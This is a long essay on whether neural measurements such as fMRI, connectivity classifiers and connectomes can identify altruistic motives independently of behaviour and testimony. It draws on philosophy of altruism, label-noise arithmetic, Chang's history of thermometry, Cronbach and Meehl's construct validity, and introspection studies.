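# Can brain imaging reveal motives without behaviour and self-report? Altruism and the correlation problem

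## Altruistic motives and the measurements that might reveal them

People help one another for different reasons, but the help can look the same. Philosophers have argued about those reasons at least since Plato, psychologists have run experiments on them for several decades, and neuroscientists have begun studying them more recently. Hein, Morishima and colleagues (2016) reported in *The brain's functional network architecture reveals human motives* that the brain's functional connections predict, with high accuracy, the motive behind an altruistic act. It remains an open question whether a brain measurement can identify a motive by itself, or only with help from what people do and say.

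Ana might give 50 pounds to a stranger's medical fund because she wants the stranger to recover, wants the good feeling that giving brings her, or wants people to think she is generous. Whatever her motive, the fund receives the same money and the stranger gets the same treatment.

### What makes a motive altruistic

Ana wants to fill in the donation form because she believes this will send money to the fund, and she wants to send the money because of something else she wants. A desire is *instrumental* if a person holds it because she believes its object will lead to something else she wants, and *ultimate* if she wants its object for its own sake. Some desires must be ultimate, because a chain of purely instrumental desires would run in a circle or never end.

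The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* bases the standard philosophical account of altruism on this distinction. An *altruistic motive* is an ultimate desire for another's well-being that helps cause an act, and an act is altruistic if at least one such motive helps cause it. A *self-interested motive* is an ultimate desire for one's own benefit, such as pleasure, money or reputation, that helps cause an act.

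*Psychological egoism* is the thesis that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Hobbes and Bentham are its best-known defenders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* illustrates it with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who supposedly broke off an argument for egoism to rescue some drowning piglets, then explained that he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day. An egoist can explain any kindness this way, and can add that the helper need not be aware of her real aim. But egoism is a claim about everyone, so one altruistic ultimate desire in one person would refute it. That would not settle Ana's motive, because she could still be giving for the glow even if other people give out of concern.

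Her good feeling is weaker evidence than it looks. Bishop Butler pointed out in 1726 that people often enjoy getting a thing because they already wanted the thing. An Ana who cares only about the stranger will probably feel good after giving too, as a by-product. But Butler's point doesn't refute egoism either, as the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued, because the desire for the thing may itself depend on a deeper desire for pleasure. Applied to Ana, the two possibilities are:

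- desire that the stranger recover → gift → pleasure
- desire for pleasure → desire that the stranger recover → gift → pleasure

Both chains contain the same gift, pleasure and desire for the stranger to recover. They differ only in their first link. So detecting Ana's pleasure, or even her desire for the stranger to recover, would not distinguish altruism from self-interest. A measurement would have to show whether she would still have that desire if she stopped believing that the recovery would please her.

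Some motives are neither altruistic nor self-interested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of someone who returns a borrowed book on time simply because he promised to. His motive is moral, but he is not acting out of concern for the lender's well-being or to gain anything for himself. Ana might likewise give because she promised her sister that she would, or because she thinks that people with her income ought to. Revenge is another example, since a person can want an enemy to suffer without expecting to gain by it. Egoism and altruism could therefore both be false as theories of what people ultimately want. A test with only two possible answers, "altruistic" and "self-interested", will misdescribe Ana if she gives to keep her promise.

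An act can have both altruistic and self-interested motives. A driver who slows down near playing children may care about the children and also want to avoid prosecution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "pure" altruism for acts with no self-interested motive, and distinguishes it from sacrifice. For example, a sick man who releases his theatre ticket so that someone else can use it may act from pure altruism while giving up nothing. Ana may well want the stranger to recover and also enjoy being the one who helped. A correct account of her motives would then include both desires, and perhaps estimate how much each contributed.

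Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an organism's own fitness (roughly, its number of descendants) and raises another's. This definition applies whatever the organism's motives, even if it has no mind. A parent who loves her child for the child's sake is therefore a psychological altruist but usually not a biological one, because her care helps her own descendants survive.

Some social scientists use "altruistic" in another sense, for help that requires a sacrifice and from which the helper can foresee no compensating benefit. By that standard, a researcher could classify people as altruists from their donations alone. This classification may be useful, but it does not show why they gave.

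### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. When neurons in a patch of brain work harder, they use more oxygen. The blood vessels normally respond by delivering more fresh blood than the extra work requires, so the amount of oxygen-depleted haemoglobin in the patch falls, which the scanner detects. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, gave volunteers a calculation task and found that the signal in the responding regions rose by only 0.37%, while blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%.

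The scanner pools all this over small boxes of tissue called voxels. According to *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, researchers often use voxels 3 mm on a side to scan people at rest in a 3-tesla machine, and 1 to 2 mm in a stronger 7-tesla one. The same paper puts the human cortex at about 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, whereas the figures in *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* work out at about 16,000. At those densities, a 3 mm voxel holds between about 400,000 and just over a million neurons, and the scanner returns one number for all of them at each moment.

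The fMRI signal is also slow. It takes 4 to 6 seconds to rise, as *Investigating the effective temporal resolution in a task-based functional MRI experiment* notes, although careful designs have detected timing differences as short as a tenth of a second. If Ana thinks of the stranger's illness and then, half a second later, of what her friends will say, the two responses will largely overlap.

Sharper scanners would not remove every difficulty, because the main limits of fMRI come from the brain's own circuitry, as Logothetis (2012) argues in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*. Networks in the cortex balance excitation against inhibition, and both can raise the demand for energy, so fMRI may confuse them. In some experiments the blood response stayed at full strength after the neurons had stopped firing, because their inputs were still active. An active region in Ana's brain might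 therefore mean that a wish for admiration is driving her, or that she is suppressing that wish. Logothetis adds that where only a few neurons carry the information of interest, the diffuse chemical signalling that probably underlies states such as motivation and attention may dominate the blood response. The researcher then can't tell what the region contributes to the task.

Even changes in blood oxygen don't always track changes in energy use. Epp and colleagues found that in about 40% of the voxels with a significant change in signal, oxygen use had moved in the opposite direction to the signal. The exact share may well change with further research, because they scanned only 40 people and estimated oxygen use by applying a model to several kinds of MRI scan, not with radioactive tracers, the gold standard. The finding is still evidence against reading every rise in signal as a rise in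 activity and every fall as a fall.

Some researchers study how brain regions act on one another instead of how active each one is. The simplest approach is to measure functional connectivity, which is whether the signals in two regions rise and fall together. This doesn't show whether region A drives region B, B drives A, or a third region drives both. *Effective connectivity* is a model-based estimate of how activity in one region influences activity in another. *Dynamic causal modelling of evoked potentials* describes a common way to get it. The researcher picks a handful of regions and writes equations for how activity in each might change activity in the others, and how the task might strengthen or weaken those influences. For fMRI, she adds equations for how neural activity produces the blood signal. A computer then searches for the connection strengths that best account for the data.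 She can compare candidate models by how probable each makes the data.

The output looks like a causal diagram, but its arrows hold only "under the assumption of a given mechanistic model", as *Brain Connectivity Plasticity in the Motor Network after Ischemic Stroke* puts it. The comparison ranks only the models that researchers specified. If all of them omit a region that matters to Ana's decision, the winning model will omit it too.

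Electrodes record neurons' electrical activity directly, so researchers don't have to infer it from changes in the blood. According to Logothetis, an electrode can isolate the pulses of single neurons right beside its tip. It also registers the combined firing of small populations within about 0.1 to 0.3 mm, and slower voltage changes, which mostly reflect signals arriving at neurons, from within about 0.5 to 3 mm. But an electrode samples only the neurons in a tiny area, and the cortex alone has some ten billion.

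A connectome is the most detailed map of a nervous system, but it doesn't record activity. It shows every neuron and every synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another. Researchers usually reconstruct it from electron-microscope images of thin slices of tissue. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) reviews the field, which began almost 40 years ago with a worm of about 300 neurons and has since reached the adult fruit fly. Only partial maps exist for humans, whose brains have up to 850,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

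A connectome is static. It shows which synapses exist but does not determine how strongly they act, and it leaves out the brain's chemical state and the neurons' activity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports a related theoretical result that one wiring diagram often permits many different patterns of activity, though recordings from a small subset of the neurons can narrow them down. A complete map of Ana's synapses might contain a good deal of information about what she is disposed to want, but by itself it would not show which desire motivated her to give the money that afternoon.

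### From measurements to categories

These instruments produce numbers, and researchers often use a classifier to get from those numbers to a category such as "altruistic". A classifier is a statistical rule, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns new measurements to a category. The older and still common analysis tests each voxel separately to see whether its signal follows the task. A classifier uses many voxels at once and can detect a pattern that no single voxel shows.

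Suppose a researcher scans 60 people while each decides on a donation, and has a label for each person, either "altruistic" or "self-interested". Each scan becomes a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, one per voxel or one per estimated connection. A simple classifier gives each number a weight and adds up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If the score is above zero, the output is "altruistic"; otherwise, it is "self-interested". Fitting the classifier means adjusting the weights w and the constant b until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

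Agreement on those 60 people proves very little, because with tens of thousands of voxels, some set of weights will almost always sort so small a group perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by coin toss. A better test is to apply the rule to people whose scans were not used to fit it. A rule fitted to coin-toss labels will get about half of them right, which is chance for two equally common categories. If a rule does reliably better than that on new people, something in their brains correlates with the label.

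The data a researcher holds back from training determine what a test of the classifier can show. *Interactive shape and color representation in visual working memory for colored objects*, a study of how people keep coloured objects in mind, divides its scanning runs into odd and even halves so that the training and test data are independent. Testing on held-back runs can show that a pattern recurs from one run to the next. Reading Ana's motive with a rule fitted to strangers requires a harder test, on people whose scans were not used in training.

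That study had four kinds of trial, and the researchers knew how to label each trial because they had set it up. Nobody can set up a motive the way one puts a coloured object on a screen, so labels for motives may be wrong. The usual test doesn't reveal such errors, because it assumes the labels are correct and measures how often the classifier matches them.

Suppose the researcher asked all 60 people why they gave and used their answers to label their brain scans. If Ana gave to look generous, she may well say that she wanted the stranger to get better, and may believe it. Her scan would then be labelled "altruistic", and a classifier that gave it that label would be counted as correct. The classifier could reach 100% accuracy on new people and still be predicting only what people say about their motives. More volunteers or a better scanner would not help, because the error is in the labels.

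The researcher could watch what people do when circumstances change, as the psychologist Daniel Batson did in his experiments on empathy and helping, or she could try to induce different motives in different volunteers. But then she needs some reason to think that the behaviour reveals the motive, or that the attempt to induce it worked, and the obvious evidence is again what people do and say. The correlation argument starts from this problem. It holds that a neural reading of a motive gets its meaning and credibility only from correlation with behaviour and testimony. Whether the argument succeeds depends on where the labels come from when the category is a motive.

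## The argument that neural readings depend on behaviour and testimony

The correlation argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A neural record describes activity or wiring, and contains no label for a motive.
2. To read a motive from the record, a researcher needs a rule that links neural patterns to motives.
3. She must learn that rule from cases in which she already knows the motive.
4. She can know motives only through behaviour and testimony, meaning what people say about their own states, including their answers on rating scales.
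5. So she cannot read motives from neural records without behaviour and testimony.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Even a complete map of Ana's synapses, combined with a recording of every neuron, would list only cells, connections and firing times. These data may contain all the information about her motive, but nobody could identify it without knowing which neural patterns correspond to which motives, just as nobody could cook from a recipe in an unknown script without a dictionary.

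Using the rule in premise 2, the dictionary, is a case of reverse inference, or concluding from brain activity that a particular mental process is taking place. Neuroscientists have long argued about when such inferences are sound, and the success of classifiers has raised hopes of settling the matter. Weiskopf (2021) advises caution about those hopes in *What Decoding Can’t Do*. In the correlation argument, a classifier is a rule of this kind, so it satisfies premise 2, but someone still has to supply the cases it learns from.

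A researcher might try to get round premise 3 by having a computer group similar scans without using labels. If the scans of 60 donors fell into two distinct groups, that would be a real finding, but the groups might differ in motive, in handedness or in how well people slept the night before. To find out which, she would have to learn something about the people in each group. She might instead start from a theory of which neural process an altruistic motive is, but she would then need known cases to test it.

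Premise 4 is too simple, because researchers also rely on the situations they put people in. In an experiment at the University of Oregon, volunteers watched $20 transfers go to charities or to themselves, and had no control over either. The psychologist Ulrich Mayr argues in the university's *Are Acts of Kindness Random?* that this lack of control removes non-altruistic motives, because a volunteer who can't influence the transfers can't pursue her own interest. If her brain's reward areas respond more strongly to the charity's gains than to her own, he takes that as a measure of pure altruism that she could not easily fake.

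Mayr can classify a volunteer this way without asking her anything. But he needs a reason to call those areas "reward areas", and the obvious one is that they respond to things people choose, work for or say they enjoy. The measure also does not identify a motive in the sense used here, because a motive has to help cause an act. A volunteer who is delighted when a charity gains may, once she has a choice, give in order to feel that delight.

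Other experimenters try to induce a motive. According to Medical Xpress' *Brain connectivity reveals hidden motives* (2016), when Hein and colleagues activated empathy in selfish participants, those participants came to resemble prosocial ones in both brain connectivity and altruistic behaviour. The change in behaviour is part of the evidence that the induction worked. Premise 4 should therefore add that researchers can also know motives through situations, provided they have learned from behaviour and testimony what those situations do to people. The conclusion still follows with that addition.

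### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

The conclusion is less clear than it looks, because "cannot do without" might mean any of three things:

- The *discovery claim* is that researchers need behaviour and testimony to find the rule.
- The *cap claim* is that a neural reading can never be more accurate than the behaviour and testimony behind its labels.
- The *constitution claim* is that behaviour and testimony are part of what having a motive is.

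The four premises support only the discovery claim. They concern how a researcher learns a rule, not how well the rule will perform afterwards or what motives are made of. Similarly, researchers might develop a blood test for measles by starting with patients who have the typical rash. The finished test could then detect the infection in someone without a rash, and rule it out in someone whose rash has another cause. The researchers needed the rash to develop the test, but the rash doesn't limit the test's accuracy and isn't part of being infected.

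The constitution claim requires a further premise about the nature of mind, which Levin and Aharon supply in the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology*. They argue that reverse inference could go beyond the limits of behaviour-based methods only if each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. They reject that view in favour of functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role, and conclude that reverse inference can't exceed those limits. *Reverse inference and mind brain identity* likewise traces the hope of outdoing behavioural methods to an assumption that behaviour plays no constitutive role in classifying mental kinds.

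Even if having a motive consists partly in being disposed to behave in certain ways, as they claim, it is doubtful that the cap follows. People never get the chance to act on most of their dispositions. Ana may be disposed to withhold her 50 pounds if the fund keeps its donors anonymous, but if the fund always publishes their names, nothing she does will reveal that disposition. A scan could conceivably still carry information about it.

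### Two kinds of error in the labels

Arithmetic shows that the cap claim is wrong for one kind of label error and nearly right for another. The claim is intuitive because, if a classifier learns everything from its labels, it seems that it couldn't be more accurate than they are.

Suppose that 20% of a researcher's labels are wrong, and that the errors are random: each donor, whatever her motive and whatever her scan looks like, has the same one-in-five chance of getting the wrong label. Perhaps an assistant was careless with the data entry. Suppose also that a classifier identifies the true motive 90% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent of the assistant's. With two categories, the classifier and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

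| | Label right (80%) | Label wrong (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right (90%) | 72%, agree | 18%, disagree |
| Classifier wrong (10%) | 8%, disagree | 2%, agree |

The classifier's score in the usual test is its agreement with the labels, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, or 74%. This makes it look less accurate than the labels, although it is correct for 90% of donors and the labels are correct for 80%. A perfect classifier would score 80%.

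A classifier can be more accurate than its labels in this way because random labelling errors are equally likely for every brain pattern. Take all the donors whose scans show a particular pattern, and let p be the share of them who have an altruistic motive. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the share labelled "altruistic" will be 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, which is above one half exactly when p is. So with enough donors, a rule that picks the more common label for each pattern also picks the more common motive.

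If the researcher knows the labels' error rate, she can work backwards from the score to the classifier's accuracy: (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. If the two kinds of mistake tend to fall on the same donors, or on different ones, the same classifier and labels could agree on anywhere from 70% to 90% of donors.

Errors about motives are unlikely to be random, though, because people have reasons to think well of themselves. Suppose a researcher labels the motives of 100 donors by what they report. Fifty gave out of concern and say so, and 35 gave for their own benefit and say so. The other 15 also gave for their own benefit, but they have deceived themselves and sincerely report concern, so the researcher labels them "altruistic". A classifier that reproduces every label scores 100% but is right about only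 85 donors. A classifier that is right about all 100 donors scores 85%, because it disagrees with the labels of the 15 who deceived themselves. A researcher who chooses by score will therefore choose the less accurate classifier.

Whether training would produce the better classifier depends partly on luck. If the 15 look just like the 35 open egoists on every feature the classifier uses, 70% of the scans that look this way are labelled "self-interested", so the classifier will correctly apply that label to all 50. But a brain scan may also contain traces of how a person describes her gift to herself. A flexible classifier will learn to use those traces to separate the 15 from the 35, because doing so improves its score. If the self-deceived outnumbered the open egoists, even the simpler classifier would get both groups wrong.

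When labels contain systematic errors, a researcher whose only evidence is agreement with those labels can't show that a classifier is more accurate than they are. If the classifier calls Ana self-interested and her label is "altruistic", the researcher can't tell which is mistaken. To find out, the researcher needs another kind of evidence, as people did when they first found that instrument readings conflicted with what they felt with their hands.

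### How thermometers came to correct touch

People originally judged temperature by how hot things felt. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how they came to trust instruments more than their sense of touch. The earliest instruments were thermoscopes, which have no numerical scale but contain a fluid that visibly expands as it warms. People accepted them because the fluid generally rose when things felt hotter.

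People first trusted thermoscopes because they agreed with the sensation of heat, then began using them to correct it. Someone who puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in a lukewarm basin, will feel the basin as cool with the first hand and warm with the second. A thermoscope gives one reading for the whole basin, and people trust that reading over their hands. Chang, quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course slides on the book, explains that a later standard must agree sufficiently with the earlier one but need not follow from it, and may contradict it in particular cases.

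Numerical thermometers raised a problem much like the one in premise 3, which Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. To measure a quantity X that she can't observe, a scientist infers it from an observable quantity Y using a law, X = f(Y). But to discover or test that law, she would already have to know the values of X. This mattered in practice because different liquids expand differently. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers matched at the freezing and boiling points of water, but when the mercury one read 50°C, the alcohol one read 44°C and the water one 26°C. Nobody had an independent measure of the true temperature to show which was correct.

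In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress with a more modest test. He reasoned that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation, so if a type of thermometer measures one, instruments of that type should at least agree with one another. The test assumed hardly anything else about heat. Regnault varied details that shouldn't matter and compared the readings. According to NYU, when his air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other.

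Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had not proved the air thermometer correct, only more consistent than its rivals. If several types had passed his test but disagreed, the test could not have decided between them. Further support came from combining instruments with different weaknesses. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and their readings converged on about −40°C. Any one of them might have been wrong at so low a temperature, but they were unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount.

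Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Researchers start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use the results to refine or correct it. He compares it to examining his scratched glasses while wearing them, according to NYU. The history refutes the cap claim as a general principle, since thermometers were developed with touch as the initial standard and are now far more accurate than touch. It also shows that we can't infer what something is from how people first discovered it, since the sun has a temperature that nobody has ever felt by hand.

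### Validating a test when no criterion is final

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that psychological attributes can be measured, as physical quantities can, and used the thermometer as one of their examples. Validating a measurement means checking that it tracks what it is supposed to track. The simplest way is to compare the test with a criterion, an outcome that the researcher accepts as correct. An employer who wants to predict sales, for example, can compare test scores with actual sales. Cronbach and Meehl thought that no such criterion exists for attributes such as anxiety or hostility. A psychiatrist's rating of a patient as rigid, for instance, may rest on something as slight as the patient straightening a desk blotter.

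Their alternative was *construct validation*. A construct is an attribute that a researcher supposes people to have and that affects how they do on a test. The researcher works out what else should be true if the test measures that attribute, then checks whether it is. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies show that it correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, at 0.55 with how badly they think under painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although it should correlate with both if it measures ambition. Together, these results make anxiety a much more likely interpretation than ambition, even though none of the measures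 is a definitive measure of anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl used the term *nomological network* for the system of laws connecting a construct to other constructs and to observations. Once a test is well established in this network, psychologists can trust it over the criterion first used to validate it. They first valued Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, a psychologist who could find no fault in the testing would trust the score and ask what was distorting the teachers' view.

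A researcher could treat a neural measure of Ana's motive in the same way. If the measure tracks an ultimate desire for the stranger's recovery, then people with high scores should keep giving when nobody will find out, and should lose interest in giving once the stranger is well. Their scores should correlate only weakly with how much they care about their reputations. The researcher would count what people say about their motives as one more correlation, and might be suspicious if it was too high. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an intelligence-test item that correlated at 0.95 with children's age would be suspect, because intelligence and age are supposed to differ. Likewise, anyone who thinks that some donors deceive themselves should distrust a motive classifier that matches self-report perfectly. This gives the researcher a reason to prefer the classifier that scored 85%, which the score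 alone did not provide.

The Oregon researchers partly followed this approach, combining brain imaging with questionnaires and behavioural tests. When asked why he didn't rely on imaging alone, Mayr said that questionnaires and behavioural tests were the traditional measures of altruism, but that nobody knew whether they really captured it. All three measures are open to doubt, but each becomes somewhat more credible if their results agree.

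Whether measures of altruism validate one another depends on what the researcher means by "altruism". Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince one that a test is valid and the other that it isn't. The Oregon measures may validate one another if altruism means being pleased by other people's good fortune and acting accordingly. But if it means an ultimate desire for another's well-being, the measures don't show whether the pleasure is the goal or a by-product.

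In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists validate their measures as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. He concludes that the validity of many popular measures is unknown, and adds that without valid measures even replicable results are uninformative. A researcher who takes her labels from an existing altruism questionnaire may therefore be using a measure that nobody has properly tested.

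### Whether motives have laws of their own

Thermometers could become more reliable than touch because temperature turned out to have usable fixed points, a single value in a given situation, and lawful relations to quantities that don't depend on how things feel, such as the pressure of a gas. Motives meet these three conditions less well, though the case is not hopeless.

A fixed point for motives would be a situation in which everyone agrees what the motive is. There may be no perfect fixed points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is no easier to be sure that someone acted purely for her own sake than purely for another's. For example, a man who buys himself a healthy lunch may be thinking of the children who depend on him.

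Still, the early fixed points for temperature were poor too. Scientists tried the first night frost, melting butter and deep cellars. Even boiling water was unreliable. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water and found that it then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists had to learn which conditions made boiling a steady reference. Perhaps psychologists could begin in the same way with rough contrasts, such as a man haggling over the price of his own car and a man secretly paying a stranger's hospital bill. Most people would agree on which was more likely to be altruistic, and thermoscopes also gave only a crude ordering. A psychological egoist would dispute the second case, however, whereas nobody had reason to doubt that boiling water was hotter than snow.

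"Ana's motive" cannot meet the requirement of a single value, because she can have two motives at once. A researcher could instead measure the strength of each desire separately and then apply Regnault's test. She would fit one classifier to people choosing between charities and another to people helping a stranger in the laboratory, then compare their estimates for Ana's gift. If the estimates differed, the researcher would know that at least one classifier was faulty, even without knowing Ana's real motives. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because if both classifiers were trained on what people say, they could share the errors of self-deception, much as two mercury thermometers made of the same glass would have agreed and both been wrong.

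Motives do seem to obey some laws. For instance, an instrumental desire should disappear along with the belief that supports it. But this law involves Ana's beliefs as well as her desires. Suppose someone apparently convinces her that the stranger's recovery will give her no pleasure, and she still gives. She may have an ultimate desire for the recovery, but she may also not have been convinced, or she may have wanted admiration all along. Pierre Duhem, the French physicist and philosopher, pointed out that an experiment always tests a group of hypotheses together. Regnault reduced that problem by arranging tests that needed almost no assumptions about heat. Someone testing a motive can't easily do the same, because people with the same desire act differently when their beliefs differ.

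The known laws about motives mostly connect them to behaviour and testimony, which a neural reading is meant to correct. Researchers could instead check neural readings against effects of motives that are unreliable for different reasons from self-report, such as what donors look at, what they remember a week later, or how fast they decide. These are still behaviour in a broad sense, but a donor who has convinced herself that she is generous has probably not adjusted her eye movements to match, so such measures could provide a partly independent check.

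Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's constructs are vague because its laws are crude and half-explicit. But they insisted that a construct with no connection to behaviour has no place in psychology. On their view, a researcher could reasonably use a neural reading to overrule what Ana says about one gift, if enough other evidence about her supported the reading. The researcher could not use it to overrule everything that people in general do and say about their motives, because nothing would then be left to support the reading.

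## What testimony and behaviour can show about a motive

A researcher who wants to check a brain reading of Ana's motive can ask her why she gave, or watch what she does in other situations. Neither method gives a certain answer, because people often misjudge the causes of their own behaviour and almost any single act fits several motives. But psychologists have found ways to make behaviour more informative, and a long series of experiments has weakened some of the simplest selfish explanations of kindness.

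### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly all of them said no.

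Some of the evidence came from the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. For example, the more people who overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in the next room, the less likely any one of them is to help. Latané and Darley asked their participants, both bluntly and tactfully, whether the other people had influenced them. The participants persistently denied it.

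Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people usually explain their own behaviour by applying a theory about what causes such behaviour, as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file in which five facts varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant, then estimated how much each fact had affected their ratings. A second group, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the rating.

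For ratings of intelligence, the readers' answers were accurate, correlating at 0.94 with the facts' true effects. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. The errors are more informative than the successes because two people can both be right for different reasons, but it would be odd for readers who were observing their own thinking to make the same mistakes as people who had never seen the file.

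Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an informed observer's guess would be. Ana says she gave because she wanted the stranger to recover. Her statement does not obviously pass this test, because anyone who heard about the donation would probably have guessed the same. It may be true, but the researcher needs some reason to think it draws on more than a common theory about why people donate.

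Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their evidence. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they turned out to be poor at predicting which influences mattered. A shopper who cited the knit of the stockings might have been right that it mattered more than their position, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, went further, arguing that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that the results could reflect demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to give the answers they think the experimenter wants.

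*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) replies that the sceptics asked about the wrong thing. It distinguishes a decision process from its psychological causes, and argues that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might know that she compared the stockings and settled on one pair, without knowing what made her favour that pair. This reply helps Ana if she consciously weighed the stranger's illness against the cost of giving, because her concern was then part of the decision. It helps less if a wish for admiration kept her interested in the fund without ever coming to mind.

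There is also direct evidence that people can know how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, as rental homes or films do, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer each person's method from their choices, and compared it with their report. They found that accuracy varied a good deal, but that participants were often highly accurate, and more accurate than informed observers, which meets the standard Nisbett and Wilson had set.

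These results make a general distrust of testimony hard to defend, but they don't show that people can identify their altruistic motives. Ana is probably in the best position to know whether she wanted the stranger to recover. Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know things about their own emotions and plans that observers don't, and may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. But she may not know whether that desire produced her gift, or whether a further desire was sustaining it, because these are questions about causes, the kind people most often get wrong.

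People sometimes fail to report even a change in what they want or feel. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues in which volunteers did a learning task while receiving electric shocks, then agreed to repeat it. The experimenter gave some of them a good reason to continue by telling them the research was important, while the others were only satisfying his curiosity. The second group learned faster and had weaker skin responses to the shocks, as if the shocks now bothered them less, but they did not report significantly less pain.

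Questions about generosity also give people a reason to protect their self-esteem. Nisbett and Wilson limited this problem in most of their studies by making them as unthreatening as possible. A researcher who asks Ana why she gave to a sick stranger can't do the same, because her answer could make her look kind or vain. An anonymous questionnaire would make her less tempted to impress the researcher, but it would do little about self-deception, which leads to systematic label errors.

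The tendency to give flattering answers also makes unflattering testimony more credible. If Ana says she gave mainly so that her friends would see her name on the list, the researcher has more reason to believe her, because she has less to gain from that answer. She may still be misreporting her motive, since modest people sometimes play down their own kindness.

### Why choices alone do not reveal a motive

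Economists often avoid the problems of testimony by inferring what people want from what they choose, an approach called *revealed preference*. If Ana could have kept 50 pounds and gave it to the fund, an economist concludes that she preferred giving it. If her choices are consistent, he can summarise them in a formula and use it to predict what she will do next. A simple version is:

value to Ana = m + a × r

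Here m is the money Ana keeps, r is the money the fund receives through her, and a is the weight she gives to each pound it receives. If a sponsor tops up her donations at different rates, and she gives whenever it costs her less than 40p to get a pound to the fund, then a is 0.4.

The formula may predict her donations very well, but it doesn't explain the 0.4. That number could measure how much she cares about the stranger, how much pleasure she gets from each pound she gives, or how much admiration she expects. Each pound she gives may help the stranger and also bring her pleasure and admiration. If so, the economist can use further choices of the same kind to find a more precise value for *a*, but he still won't know what it measures.

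Some social scientists call an act altruistic if it results from a preference for improving others' welfare at some cost to oneself, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone may have this preference only as a means to something else.

To learn more, the economist must separate outcomes that normally occur together. Suppose Ana finds out that a rich donor will pay whatever part of the bill she doesn't. She no longer has a reason to give if all she wants is for the stranger to recover, but she still has one if she wants the glow of having given. Her choice is therefore evidence about which of these she wants. It still can't distinguish a desire for the glow from a desire for admiration. To test that, the economist would have to change something else, such as by keeping her name secret.

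### Giving a selfish motive a cheaper way out

Daniel Batson has used this strategy for four decades. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, defend the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, which holds that empathy for someone in need produces an ultimate desire to benefit that person. By empathy, Batson means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone who is suffering. He contrasts it with *personal distress*, which is one's own feeling of upset or alarm.

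People who feel more empathy tend to help more, but there are selfish explanations for that. One goes back to Hobbes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* recounts that he once gave alms to a beggar and, when asked why, said the gift relieved his own distress as well as the beggar's. Psychologists call the general version the *aversive-arousal reduction hypothesis*, which holds that seeing someone suffer is unpleasant and people help to stop the unpleasant feeling.

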